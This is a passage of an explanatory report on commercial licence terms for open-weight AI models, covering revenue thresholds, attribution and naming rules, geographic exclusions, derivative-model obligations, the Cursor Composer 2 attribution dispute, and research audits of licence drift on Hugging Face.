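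The K3 licence does not define "affiliates". Apache 2.0 groups companies by control, meaning ownership of at least half the shares or the power to direct management, and Falcon's licence did the same. Under the K3 licence, a small host that is 30% owned by a large cloud company cannot be sure whether to count that company's revenue. If the cloud company is an affiliate, its revenue puts the host far above $20 million.

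Qwen3.8-Max has a $50 million revenue threshold for companies that sell model access or offer an AI work assistant. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports that the threshold counts total revenue over any consecutive twelve months and that internal use is exempt. Flash-Next has no threshold, so any company in either business must get a separate licence from Qwen before using it commercially. A single developer who sells a coding assistant to a dozen customers therefore needs a licence for Flash-Next, an experimental preview, but could use Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, without asking until revenue reached $50 million.

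M3 also has a $20 million threshold, but it applies to the yearly revenue of the "products and services" that use the model. The plural suggests that a company should add them together. Revenue from the rest of the business doesn't count, and it doesn't matter how much the model contributes to a product's success. A cloud group that earns $5 million a year from an M3 endpoint only has to display the model's name and send MiniMax a one-time email, if the endpoint counts as a separate product. A software firm that adds a small M3 feature to a program with $300 million in yearly sales needs written authorisation. Under K3's terms, the results for these two firms are reversed. For Music 3, according to Comfy, MiniMax counts the company's total yearly revenue, so even two models from the same developer need separate calculations.

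Amazon counts revenue the same way as Moonshot. Cornelißen reports that Ergo's threshold is $20 million in twelve months for the company and its affiliates combined, and points out that a large group selling one model endpoint on the side will reach it quickly.

Meta's Llama 4 licence sets its threshold by monthly users rather than revenue. If the products of a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 4 came out, the company must request a licence, which Meta can refuse at its sole discretion. The threshold applies only as of the release in April 2025, so a company that reaches 700 million users in 2027 keeps its rights to Llama 4. A company that was over the threshold at release still needs to request a licence even if it later loses users. Only a handful of consumer technology groups were that large. A cloud company with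 billions in revenue and few consumer users could host Llama 4 without asking Meta.

### Displaying the model's name

Some companies that don't need permission must still show the model's name to their customers. The only condition Kimi K2's licence added to the MIT text was that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue had to display "Kimi K2" prominently on the user interface. The K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next licences set the same thresholds for displaying their own models' names, though K3's exempts internal use and access through Moonshot or a certified partner.

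The K3 licence has two $20 million revenue thresholds, which are easy to confuse. The threshold for needing a separate agreement covers the whole group's revenue over a year and applies only to sellers of model access. The threshold for the naming requirement covers a single product's revenue over a month, equivalent to $240 million a year, and applies to every kind of business. A bank with a K3 assistant in its mobile app could reach the naming threshold if the "product" is the accounts that customers manage through the app, but might not if it is the app itself, which may earn nothing.

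MiniMax requires all commercial users, however small, to display "Built with MiniMax M3", but they may put it on a website, in a blog post or in the product's documentation. Llama 4 has a similar rule for people who distribute the model or products that contain it. Ergo has no such rule. Adding a line to the documentation is little trouble, but a Chinese developer's name on the main screen may be an obstacle for a firm that sells to Western governments. Such a firm might prefer to pay for an exemption if Moonshot were willing to sell one.

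### Checking the place

Most of these licences apply worldwide, but a few developers exclude whole countries. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 withholds the rights to its multimodal models from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. All the Llama 4 models are multimodal, meaning they work with images as well as text. A company based in France is excluded even if it runs the model on servers in Virginia. The restriction does not apply to end users of a product that contains the model.

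MiniMax's video model H3 has the broadest exclusion. Its licence for the weights does not cover the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Huxiu reports that MiniMax attributes the American exclusion to a copyright suit by Hollywood studios and the others mainly to unsettled regulation. Organisations in these places can apply for their own authorisation if they promise to take compliance measures.

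The exclusion may also affect companies outside the excluded countries. Atlas Cloud, which sells hosted access to AI models, reads the H3 licence as applying the exclusion to the model's outputs as well as the download. On that reading, a Japanese studio that generates an advertisement on its own machines could breach the licence by showing it in Germany. Neither the exclusion nor H3's $20 million revenue threshold applies to MiniMax's own hosted service, which MiniMax describes as globally available with built-in safeguards. Atlas Cloud has an interest in steering customers towards hosted access, but its advice to use it is sound for a company in an excluded country that wants to use H3 soon.

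Cornelißen adds for Ergo that companies in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get their licence from an Amazon company in Luxembourg, and that the licence text does not specify a governing law or a court.

### Four firms

The table applies four of these licences to four imaginary firms. None of the firms has affiliates with other relevant businesses, and all of them run the weights themselves. The API seller stays below $20 million in every twelve-month period. For Qwen3.8-Max, the table shows only whether a firm needs a separate licence.

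| Firm | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | MiniMax M3 | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API seller with $19 million a year | No agreement | No agreement | One-time notice; shows "Built with MiniMax M3" | No agreement |
| Cloud group with $10 billion a year, $50 million of it from selling access to the model | Separate agreement | Separate licence | Written authorisation; shows "Built with MiniMax M3" | Separate agreement |
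| Software firm with $25 million a month from one product that embeds the model | No agreement; shows "Kimi K3" in the product | No agreement, unless the product is a coding or office assistant | Written authorisation; shows "Built with MiniMax M3" | No agreement |
| Bank using the model internally | No agreement | No agreement | Unclear; a notice is the cautious course | No agreement |

Only the cloud group needs permission for all four models. The answer varies most for the software firm. Its product earns $300 million a year, far above MiniMax's threshold for written authorisation, but its revenue doesn't matter under Moonshot's and Amazon's licences because it isn't selling access to the model. If the product were a coding assistant, the firm would also need Alibaba's permission. The bank has nothing to sign for three of the models. For M3 it could email the notice, but if MiniMax considered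 the bank's loans and accounts to be products using the model, the bank would be far over the threshold and would need written authorisation.

If the cloud group had only just started and earned $5 million from the model, Moonshot, Alibaba and Amazon would still require an agreement, but MiniMax would probably accept a notice instead.

None of the four licences sets a price. Under each, the company has to negotiate with the developer, which can ask for money, set other conditions or refuse. For MiniMax's models, Comfy offers a fixed monthly licence and custom annual pricing for large customers, but publishes no rates for either. A company that doesn't want to negotiate can use the developer's own hosted version, where there is one, or choose a model under a permissive licence.

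### Moonshot's revenue-share talks

Moonshot's asking price is known only from press reports. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3-related services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, in line with what it had proposed to other major customers (*Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, 26 August 2026).

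For the cloud group in the table, 30% of $50 million is $15 million a year, about three times the $4.9 million it would have owed under Falcon's default royalty. Falcon's royalty reached more companies, however, because it applied to every commercial user with more than $1 million in attributable revenue. The API seller with $19 million a year would have owed $1.8 million if all its revenue came from Falcon. The software firm would have owed $29.9 million if TII had attributed the whole $300 million to the model, or $1.4 million if the model accounted for a twentieth of the product's revenue. Neither company owes anything for K3. Moonshot asks for a larger share from far fewer companies, and it avoids most disputes over attribution because a host usually bills its customers by the amount of text the model processes.

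Reuters lists the revenue split, access to data and the auditing of token usage among the issues still unresolved. Tokens are the units of text that models process and hosts charge for. Moonshot can't see how many tokens K3 produces on Microsoft's machines, so it would have to rely on Microsoft's figures or have a right to check them.

Hosts would have to accept less revenue or raise their prices. Willison reports that at K3's release most of the providers on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 30% share would take $4.50 of the $15 for a million output tokens and leave the host $10.50 for hardware, staff and profit. A host that raised its price could lose customers to Moonshot. Hosts can also offer models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has an MIT licence and no fee. According to Huxiu, DigitalOcean's chief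 executive, Paddy Srinivasan, told Reuters that its paid agreement with Moonshot also includes help with deployment and early access to the next models.

The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google were at an early stage in August, and none of the companies would comment on them. No agreement appears to have become public by early December 2026. Politics may have complicated the talks. American officials had accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, which Moonshot denies, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in July that he might put the company on a trade blacklist. Moonshot has signed similar deals with smaller cloud platforms. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, disclosed a revenue-sharing agreement in July without giving the percentage.

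There is little sign so far that the clauses have earned much. Huxiu concluded at the end of August that they had mainly led hosts to negotiate, and that no financial report yet confirmed significant income from them. It gave the example of SiliconFlow, which its listing prospectus ranks as the largest independent seller of model access in China. SiliconFlow's total revenue in 2025 was about $7.7 million, well below the thresholds for both K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Huxiu therefore argues that in China the clauses affect only big platforms such as Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu's cloud. Interconnected, a technology blog, called K3's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Both could be right if Interconnected meant the larger Western platforms.

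The amounts could still grow. Analysts told Reuters that computing costs would keep most customers from running K3 on their own machines, so most companies that want K3 will buy it from a host. The large hosts need Moonshot's agreement. Alibaba is also seeking revenue-sharing deals for its new model. Moonshot is preparing for a possible listing in Hong Kong, and its prospectus would probably contain the first reliable figures.

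## Modifying a model and passing it on

A start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's model and publishes the result is both a licensee and a licensor. It needs permission from everyone whose work went into the model, and it can't give its own users more rights than it received. Before the release, it has five things to do:

1. List every upstream model and dataset, with the exact version of each.
2. Collect the licence texts, along with any notice files and usage policies.
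3. Mark the terms that must travel with the new model, such as notices, names, forbidden uses and limits on size or place.
4. Choose a licence for the new work that contradicts none of them.
5. Ship the texts and notices with the weights, and explain in the model card what came from where.

The list of upstream models takes the most work. A model card often names only the immediate parent, which may itself be a fine-tune of a merged model. The developer has to trace the lineage back to the models trained from scratch, because their terms can still apply to every descendant. If a training dataset consists of another model's answers, the list needs to include that model too.

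Publishing a fine-tune brings the same licence duties whether it cost $50 or $1 million to make, so a cost cut-off doesn't work for deciding when those duties apply. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports one such cut-off. The delivery company DoorDash told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it had put 25 Chinese model families to more than trivial use, counting a use only if it cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. That may be a sensible way to measure dependence.

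### Fine-tunes, merges, adapters and distilled models

Licences differ in how they define a derivative, and some don't define it. The MIT licence requires its notice in "all copies or substantial portions" but doesn't specify how much a modifier must change before the result no longer counts as a portion. Fine-tuning may slightly change every number in the file. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, a guide for companies, treats fine-tuned weights as derived from the original and says the notice must go with them, but adds that no court has settled whether fine-tuning creates a derivative work. Keeping the notice is easy, so few modifiers have a reason to test whether they could drop it. The same applies to compressed copies of a model.

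Kimi K3's licence applies its revenue and display clauses to "derivative works" without defining the term. The RAIL licence for BLOOM defines derivatives much more broadly than most licences. Its definition covers any model made by transferring patterns from BLOOM's weights, activations or outputs so that the new model performs similarly, and it expressly mentions distillation.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest method averages them number by number. The result contains something of each parent, so every parent's licence terms apply. Averaging requires models with the same layout, and it tends to work well only when they share an ancestor. If a model labelled Apache 2.0 merges smoothly with a Llama model, the developer should check whether the first model is a mislabelled Llama fine-tune.

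An adapter published on its own probably carries no duties under Apache 2.0. But Llama's naming rule depends on how the developer made the new model, not on what the file contains. Training an adapter means running the Llama weights, so the rule probably applies, unless an adapter is too incomplete to be "an AI model". The question matters less for K3 because users of the adapter also have to load K3, so they need their own permission under Moonshot's licence whatever the adapter's author does.

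| Licence | Fine-tune or merge | Adapter on its own | Model trained on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Notice and licence text | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Apache 2.0 | Notices, licence text, statement of changes | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| Llama 4 | Agreement, notice file, use policy, "Llama" in the name | Probably "Llama" in the name | "Llama" in the name |
| Kimi K3 | Licence text; revenue and display clauses | Clauses apply to whoever loads K3 with it | No mention |
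| RAIL (BLOOM) | Licence text and use restrictions | Probably the same as a fine-tune | The same as a fine-tune, if the new model performs similarly |

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) forbade users to improve any other large language model with Llama 2 or its outputs, except Llama 2 itself and its derivatives. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that Llama 3 had the same restriction and that Meta has allowed the practice since Llama 3.1, provided the developer gives the correct attribution. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison, shows the words "or any outputs or results" in the clause that requires a model's name to start with "Llama". A developer with a dataset of Llama answers therefore has to know which version produced them, because it may train a rival model on Llama 3.1 answers if it follows the naming rule, but may not train one on Llama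 3 answers.

These rules bind people who accepted Meta's licence. Someone who downloads a set of Llama answers from a third party, and never takes a copy of Llama, has not accepted it. Meta could restrict that person only if it had some right in the answers themselves, and its claim to one looks weak.

### Naming the base model

Meta's naming rule applies to developers of any size. If they use Llama or its outputs to make a model and then distribute it or make it available, the model's name must begin with "Llama". "Made available" seems to include models that customers can reach only through an API, so the rule would apply even if the weights stay private. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same rule, and also requires the words "Built with Llama" on a website, user interface, blog post, "about" page or product documentation. The Llama 3 licence required names to begin with "Llama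 3". A merge of a Llama 3 model and a Llama 3.1 model can satisfy both licences with a name that begins with "Llama 3".

Under Moonshot's display clause, a modifier may give a K3 fine-tune any name, but a product above the clause's size thresholds must show "Kimi K3" on its user interface. The required words change with each version, so a product that moves from one Kimi model to the next has to change its label. The Kimi K2.5 licence, as users quoted it on release day in *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, has the same paragraph as K2's, but with "Kimi K2.5" as the name to display.

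The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let a company that keeps its modified model on its own servers present it as its own without naming the base model.

### Binding the next recipient

Developers who restrict how people use a model also want the restrictions to apply to anyone who receives a modified version. Meta therefore requires distributors to pass on the Llama agreement, which incorporates its use policy, and a file called "Notice" with a set line of attribution. The 700-million-user threshold doesn't apply to those who receive Llama as part of an integrated end-user product.

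The RAIL licence requires more of the modifier, who must include the use restrictions as an enforceable term in their own agreement with recipients and tell them that the restrictions apply. A modifier who only puts the licence file in the download folder may not have met these requirements.

Some custom terms extend to hosted services. *Model License*, one developer's custom text on Hugging Face, requires distributors to give recipients the source of the model and a copy of the agreement. Recipients include people who receive "products or services using them", so even a host that sells only the model's answers would apparently have to send its customers the agreement.

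Moonshot AI's added clauses are harder for a modifier to drop under its K3 licence than under its K2 licence. The K2 licence puts the display requirement in an extra paragraph after the standard MIT text and its disclaimer. The standard text requires distributors to include "this permission notice", and a modifier could argue that the extra paragraph isn't part of that notice and leave it out. The modifier's customers would then receive what looks like a plain MIT licence. The K3 licence makes the revenue and display clauses numbered conditions of the permission itself, so a modifier who omits them omits part of the notice.

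Modifiers can usually release a permissively licensed model under custom terms, because MIT and Apache 2.0 let them add restrictions as long as they keep the notices. They can't release a model with custom terms under a permissive licence. Two strict licences may also be incompatible. The GPL, the best-known licence that requires derivative works to keep the same terms, forbids distributors to add restrictions, while Meta requires distributors of Llama models to pass on its use policy. Publishing a merge of a GPL model and a Llama model would therefore break one of the two licences, although a firm could still run the merge privately. Recording Law notes that few commercial developers release models under the GPL, so the conflict is more likely to come from a dataset or a research model.

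### A merged model with the wrong licence

Suppose a legal software firm in Chicago merges an Apache 2.0 model with a Llama 3.1 model with the same architecture. It fine-tunes the result on annotated contracts released under the non-commercial Creative Commons BY-NC licence, and publishes the weights as "ClauseHelper-8B" under MIT. It plans to sell a contract checker that runs on those weights.

| Fault | Repair |
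|---|---|
| The MIT label offers unrestricted use of weights that are partly Meta's | Put the Llama 3.1 licence on the merged model, and keep MIT for the firm's own code |
| The name hides the Llama parent | Rename it, for example "Llama-ClauseHelper-8B" |
| The download lacks Meta's agreement and notice file | Add both, and point to the use policy |
| The product page doesn't mention Llama | Add "Built with Llama" there or in the documentation |
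| The Apache licence text and notices are missing | Restore them, and record the merge and fine-tuning in the weights files' metadata |
| The contracts dataset bars commercial use | Return to the merged checkpoint and fine-tune on other data, or buy a commercial licence |

If the firm wants a permissive release, it has to drop the Llama parent and fine-tune the Apache model alone. It would still have to keep the Apache licence text and notices alongside any MIT licence for its own changes.

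Correcting the model page doesn't correct the copies people have already downloaded. The MIT label never gave those users any rights from Meta, because the firm couldn't grant them, and some users may have built products assuming it did. The firm should say on the page that the old label was wrong and which terms apply.

The firm can fix everything except the dataset in an afternoon. Lawyers disagree on whether a licence for training data also covers the trained weights, and American courts have split on whether training on copyrighted work needs permission. Recording Law contrasts *Kadrey v. Meta*, where the court found fair use, with *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, where the court did not. If the firm needed no permission, the non-commercial limit binds it only as a contract, for instance because somebody clicked to accept it. If it did need permission, it broke the terms when it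 trained a model for a commercial product, and relabelling the weights "non-commercial" afterwards would reduce the harm without undoing the breach. Nobody can simply delete a dataset from finished weights, so it helps to save a checkpoint before adding each new source of data.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The best-known dispute over an unnamed base model involves Cursor, a coding tool that many professional programmers use. Its developer, Anysphere, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. In the launch post, Anysphere credited the improvement to Cursor's "first continued pretraining run", according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here*. Continued pretraining means training an existing model on another large body of text, so a specialist could have guessed that Composer 2 had a base model, but Anysphere didn't name it in the post.

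A developer called Fynn found evidence of Composer 2's origin within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a local proxy and saw that the identifier of the requested model contained "kimi-k2p5-rl", which suggested Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with added reinforcement learning. Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 too. On Cursor's forum, in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted the display clause from the Kimi licence and asked why Cursor hadn't followed it.

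Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president for developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on K2.5. He said that about a quarter of the computing power behind it had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said that leaving Kimi out of the launch post was a mistake. By Robinson's figure, Cursor did substantial work of its own, but the display clause applies to any derivative work, however much training the modifier adds.

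Moonshot's public position changed within days. *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* recounts that several Moonshot employees first posted that Cursor had not asked them for a licence, then deleted the posts. On 20 March the company's Kimi account congratulated Cursor and said it was proud to see K2.5 "provide the foundation". It added that Cursor used K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

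Both statements may have been accurate. The employees may have looked for an agreement with Cursor and found none because Moonshot's agreement was with Fireworks. Some observers guessed instead that Cursor had paid Moonshot after the posts spread, but they had little evidence beyond the deletions.

The Fireworks agreement makes it much harder to say that Cursor used K2.5 without permission, but Cursor may still have had to display the name. Moonshot's statement doesn't mention the display clause, and the companies don't appear to have published the agreement, which could have waived the clause, repeated it or left it out. VentureBeat wrote that Cursor's use was commercially licensed and that Cursor might not originally have met the attribution requirements, and both claims can be true.

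If the public K2.5 licence did apply, the problem was its display clause, which applies above either $20 million in monthly revenue or 100 million monthly users. The MIT notice was probably not a problem, because Cursor offered Composer 2 only inside its own product and gave customers no copy of the weights. Recording Law thinks that Cursor probably exceeded both thresholds and points to its growth and Anysphere's $29.3 billion valuation. A valuation isn't revenue, but $20 million a month is plausible for a company of that value, while 100 million monthly users is implausible for a programmers' tool.

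Moonshot later added an exemption for customers of its certified partners to K3's public terms, but the exemption might not cover a company in Cursor's position. The display clause applies to the software "or any derivative works", while the exemption refers only to the software. A customer that trains its own version on a partner's machines therefore can't be certain that the result is exempt, and would do well to get written confirmation.

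Cursor has named the base model since the dispute. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, published on Cursor's site, Rush writes that the training started from K2.5 and thanks the teams behind Kimi and Fireworks. Cursor states on its page for the next version, Composer 2.5, that this model starts from the same checkpoint. These pages disclose the base model to customers, but they wouldn't satisfy the K2.5 clause if it applied, because the clause requires the name on the product's user interface. If Cursor had started from Llama 4 instead, it would have had to put "Llama" at the front of Composer's name from the first day, whatever its revenue.

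The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) took up the case in their joint report of November 2026, warning that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees want American companies to rely less on Chinese models, so they had reason to choose a striking example, but Cursor's own admissions support this part of their account. Anysphere told them that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company has neither decided to do this nor set a timetable. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August and has since renamed Grok Build, is also training a much larger model from scratch.

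The committees' recommendations include a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. Such a list would have included K2.5 at launch. It would tell customers where a product comes from, whereas Moonshot's clause exists to give Moonshot credit.

### Rakuten and Windsurf

Days after the Composer 2 launch, the Japanese e-commerce group Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0. Recording Law says that Rakuten built the model from DeepSeek V3, which DeepSeek had released under the MIT licence, and deleted the licence file from the repository. It calls this an unambiguous violation, but its summary of the incident lists Rakuten's compliance as unclear. It includes no response from the company.

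The accusation against Rakuten is simpler than the one against Cursor because the MIT licence has no thresholds. If Rakuten published weights derived from V3 without DeepSeek's copyright notice and licence text, it didn't meet the licence's only condition, however much training it had added. The release would meet that condition if the notice and text appeared elsewhere in it, since the licence doesn't require a separate file. Otherwise, Rakuten could quickly restore the file, which would help everyone who downloads the model afterwards.

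Recording Law also mentions press reports that six of ten major Japanese models started from DeepSeek or Qwen. That alone is no breach.

Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, publicly acknowledged that it had fine-tuned GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model. The disclosure was good practice, but the standard permissive licences don't require it of a company that never distributes the weights. Recording Law overlooks this when it praises the disclosure as the transparency that open-source licences require. A customer that needs to know which model its coding tool runs on should ask the vendor, and have the contract name the model and require notice if the base model changes.

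## Auditing whether licence terms were followed

A developer that releases weights seldom learns whether users keep to the licence. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who use software to scan Hugging Face and GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code. In one audit, more than a third of the links between a model and an application using it were counted as breaking the model's licence. In another, fewer than one in twenty models labelled with a permissive licence included the licence text. The researchers counted carefully, but many of these cases are probably not breaches.

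### Applications that load a restricted model

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (September 2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced licences from training data through models to finished software. They collected the records of 364,917 datasets and 1.6 million models, and picked out the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" on Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub for Python code that loads one of these models, leaving out code that only mentions a model in a comment, and found about 140,000 applications. They identified each application's licences with ScanCode, a program that compares files with a library of known licence texts.

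The team sorted the licences into categories, including "ML licences" for terms written for AI models, such as Llama's and the RAIL licences. A table of rules determined which categories could follow each other. If a model had an ML licence and the application that loaded it had a permissive one, that counted as a violation.

The team found 128,568 violations in 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%). In 84.9% of the violations, the model had an ML licence and the application a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the applications that used a model under an ML licence had an ML licence themselves. The team calls this loss of terms licence drift.

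The result depends heavily on the rules used. Jewitt and colleagues ran the same links through a table from an earlier study and got 1.1%, while a table based on the European Union's licensing tool gave 3.2%. They explain that both tables were made for ordinary software and can't recognise restrictions on use. That is a good reason to distrust the low figures, though it doesn't show that the higher figure is right.

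A typical application in the sample has a line of code that names the model and downloads its weights from Hugging Face to the user's machine when the program runs. The application's author does not distribute the weights, and the application's MIT licence covers only the author's own code. The user gets the model and its licence from the model's developer. For most Llama models, the user must also accept Meta's terms on Hugging Face before downloading the weights.

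The duties to pass on licence terms mostly apply to people who distribute a model or a product that contains it. Under Apache 2.0, works that "merely link (or bind by name)" to the interfaces of the original are not derivative works. Jewitt and colleagues take a broader view, reading ML licences as commonly requiring applications to include the model's terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. In a later study, they suggest that developers may not realise that integrating a model creates a derivative work.

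Their reading is right for an application that includes the weights, for example in an installer or a container image (a package holding a program and everything it needs to run), but much weaker for one that only names the model. The team checked that the code loads the model, but not whether the application contains a copy. GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, and most Llama models take up gigabytes. Most of the 109,214 links from an ML licence to a permissive one therefore probably involve no redistribution and aren't breaches by the application's author.

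The missing terms can still do harm. A company that finds an MIT-licensed application on GitHub may build a product on it without noticing that the licence of the model inside forbids some uses. The company itself would then be breaking that licence.

### Labels without a licence

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026), Jewitt and colleagues did a simpler check of whether the licence text was present. They use "permissive washing" to mean labelling a work as free to use while leaving out the documents its licence relies on.

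The audit covered 124,278 supply chains, each a path from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of them, the dataset, the model and the application were each labelled as MIT, Apache 2.0 or the similar BSD-3-Clause licence. A model passed the audit if ScanCode found at least 90% of the licence text and at least one copyright notice.

The fully permissive chains contained 4,077 models:

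| What the model's files contained | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The licence text | 171 | 4.2% |
| A copyright notice | 197 | 4.8% |
| Both | 132 | 3.2% |
| Neither | 3,841 | 94.2% |

So 3,906 models, or 95.8%, lacked the text. Large organisations did no better. Among the 15 verified organisations with the most followers, 7 of 462 models and datasets had both elements, while 74.2% of the applications on GitHub had both. The team suggests that the two sites encourage different habits. GitHub developers usually add a licence file, while Hugging Face lets an uploader choose a label in the header of the model card.

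The team searched for licence information only in README files and files with likely names, such as LICENSE or NOTICE. To test this method, they scanned every file in 364 model repositories and found that it had missed the licence information completely in only eight.

A missing licence text is not always a breach, though. MIT and Apache 2.0 oblige people who pass on someone else's work to include the licence. A developer that publishes its own model without the text isn't in breach, because it doesn't need its own permission. The audit doesn't separate original models from modified ones. Across Hugging Face, 29.6% of models have a named base model. If the same share applied to the 3,906 models without a text, about 1,150 of them would be derived from another model, and some of those from the publisher's own earlier work. This rough estimate suggests that the number of real breaches is far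 below 3,906.

Jewitt and colleagues' larger worry, that users may have no permission without the licence text, seems too pessimistic when the owner chose the label. Apache 2.0's appendix tells authors to apply the licence with a short notice that links to the full text, and a label on a model page works much the same way. An owner who labelled a model "MIT" would also struggle to sue someone for relying on that label. The researchers say that they aren't lawyers and that they measured what downstream developers see, regardless of what the uploader intended.

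A licence label is much less useful if the uploader does not own everything in the model. In that case a complete licence file doesn't help either, because nobody can license rights they don't have. An auditor therefore has to check where the model came from as well as its files.

The same audit also took the few models with complete documents and checked whether the applications that loaded them kept their copyright notices. It found the notice in only 121 of 2,104 links between a model and an application (5.75%). Again, an application that only names a model contains no copy of it to attach a notice to.

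### Unknown licences that become definite

In July 2026 the same group turned to works with no licence. Almost seventy percent of the models on Hugging Face carry none, according to RedMonk's *hugging face licensing* (2026). *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains and found that 62.3% passed through at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. In 91,067 chains, or 39.2%, an unknown licence became a definite label further down, which the paper calls licence laundering.

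Of the 87,639 chains with a known licence at every step, 37.5% lost a licence category along the way, meaning that another known category replaced it. Permissive terms remained in place from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, compared with less than 7% for every category with stricter obligations.

One example of what the study counts is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model that turns sentences into numbers so that a program can compare them. It is labelled Apache 2.0, and 1,656 applications in the sample use it. Its developers list 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms, which require derivatives to keep the same licence.

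The number of chains overstates the number of people involved, because the 232,270 chains lead to only 24,076 applications. Each application has nearly ten chains on average because a model trained on several datasets adds a chain for each one. The most heavily used tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounts for 89.5% of the cases in which a licensed model was trained on an unlicensed dataset. ImageNet-1K, a standard image-recognition dataset, was used to train 243 models, and 1,709 applications rely on those models. If its owners published clear terms, thousands of chains would no longer be classed as "unknown".

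The study also counts the label "other" as unknown. Hugging Face users often choose "other" for a custom licence, so a model with carefully written terms can be grouped with a model that has none. Jewitt and colleagues accept that this may overstate the total. They add that they compared labels without reading the licences and sampled only models that declare their training data, about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. This may be one reason why 4.2% of links from models under ML licences stayed in that category in this study, ten times the share in the 2025 audit.

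"Laundering" is a strong word for some of these cases. A developer that trains a model on ImageNet and releases it under Apache 2.0 is licensing its own rights in the weights, without promising anything about the photographs. It is unsettled whether a licence on training data carries over to the weights, so nobody can say how many of the 91,067 chains involve a breach.

Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label that the rights holders had never approved. In a lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated books, the judge held that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026. A proper licence file next to the dataset would not have protected the company, because its liability came from how it got the books.

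### Fine-tunes with looser terms than their parent

Licence drift is most likely to be a breach when one model derives from another, because someone who publishes a fine-tuned model usually passes on weights. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to build family trees of models. The licences differed in 14.98% (about 48,000) of the 320,065 parent-child pairs they compared.

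Licence changes from parent to child models mostly went in one direction. The researchers looked for the order of licences that best fitted the changes, and 84% of the changes followed it. Gemma's and Llama's licences came near the beginning, and Apache 2.0 and the GPL came later. Google's Gemma licence lists forbidden uses, and when a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT.

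Some of these 48,000 changes were legitimate. MIT comes before Apache 2.0 in the order, and a modifier may move from MIT to Apache 2.0 if the MIT notice stays with the copies. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Carelessness could also explain many of the changes. The same study found that a derivative model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivative models' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Developers who let a program write the card may never have thought about the licence.

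Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, examined 908,449 models with a recorded parent or child. They found that a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one in 8.05% of fine-tuning links, 4.06% of links to compressed copies, 3.03% of merges and 1.59% of adapters. They think people who spend money and private data on fine-tuning may wrongly assume the result is entirely theirs.

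The 8.05% is probably the best available estimate of real breaches among fine-tuned models, because it leaves out harmless changes between permissive licences. It could still be too high, because some uploaders put the parent's terms in the model card or a separate file, where a program that reads labels doesn't look. Chae and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's distilled models are subject to both the MIT licence and the terms of the models they were built on, so the label "MIT" on its own would be misleading. The estimate could also be too low, because uploaders who hide a model's parent don't appear in the family trees, and they may be the most likely to break its licence.

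The study found a compliance risk or a labelling problem in 55.46% of the models, but this is weak evidence of breaches because most of these cases involve missing, unknown or inconsistent labels, which affect 50.6% of the models. Among adapters, 56.67% have no licence, compared with 4.49% of their parent models. A permissive parent licence may impose no conditions on an adapter published alone, but people who download an unlicensed adapter have no clear permission to use it. Han and colleagues describe their results as warnings for an analyst to check, not as legal findings.

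### Asking the developers

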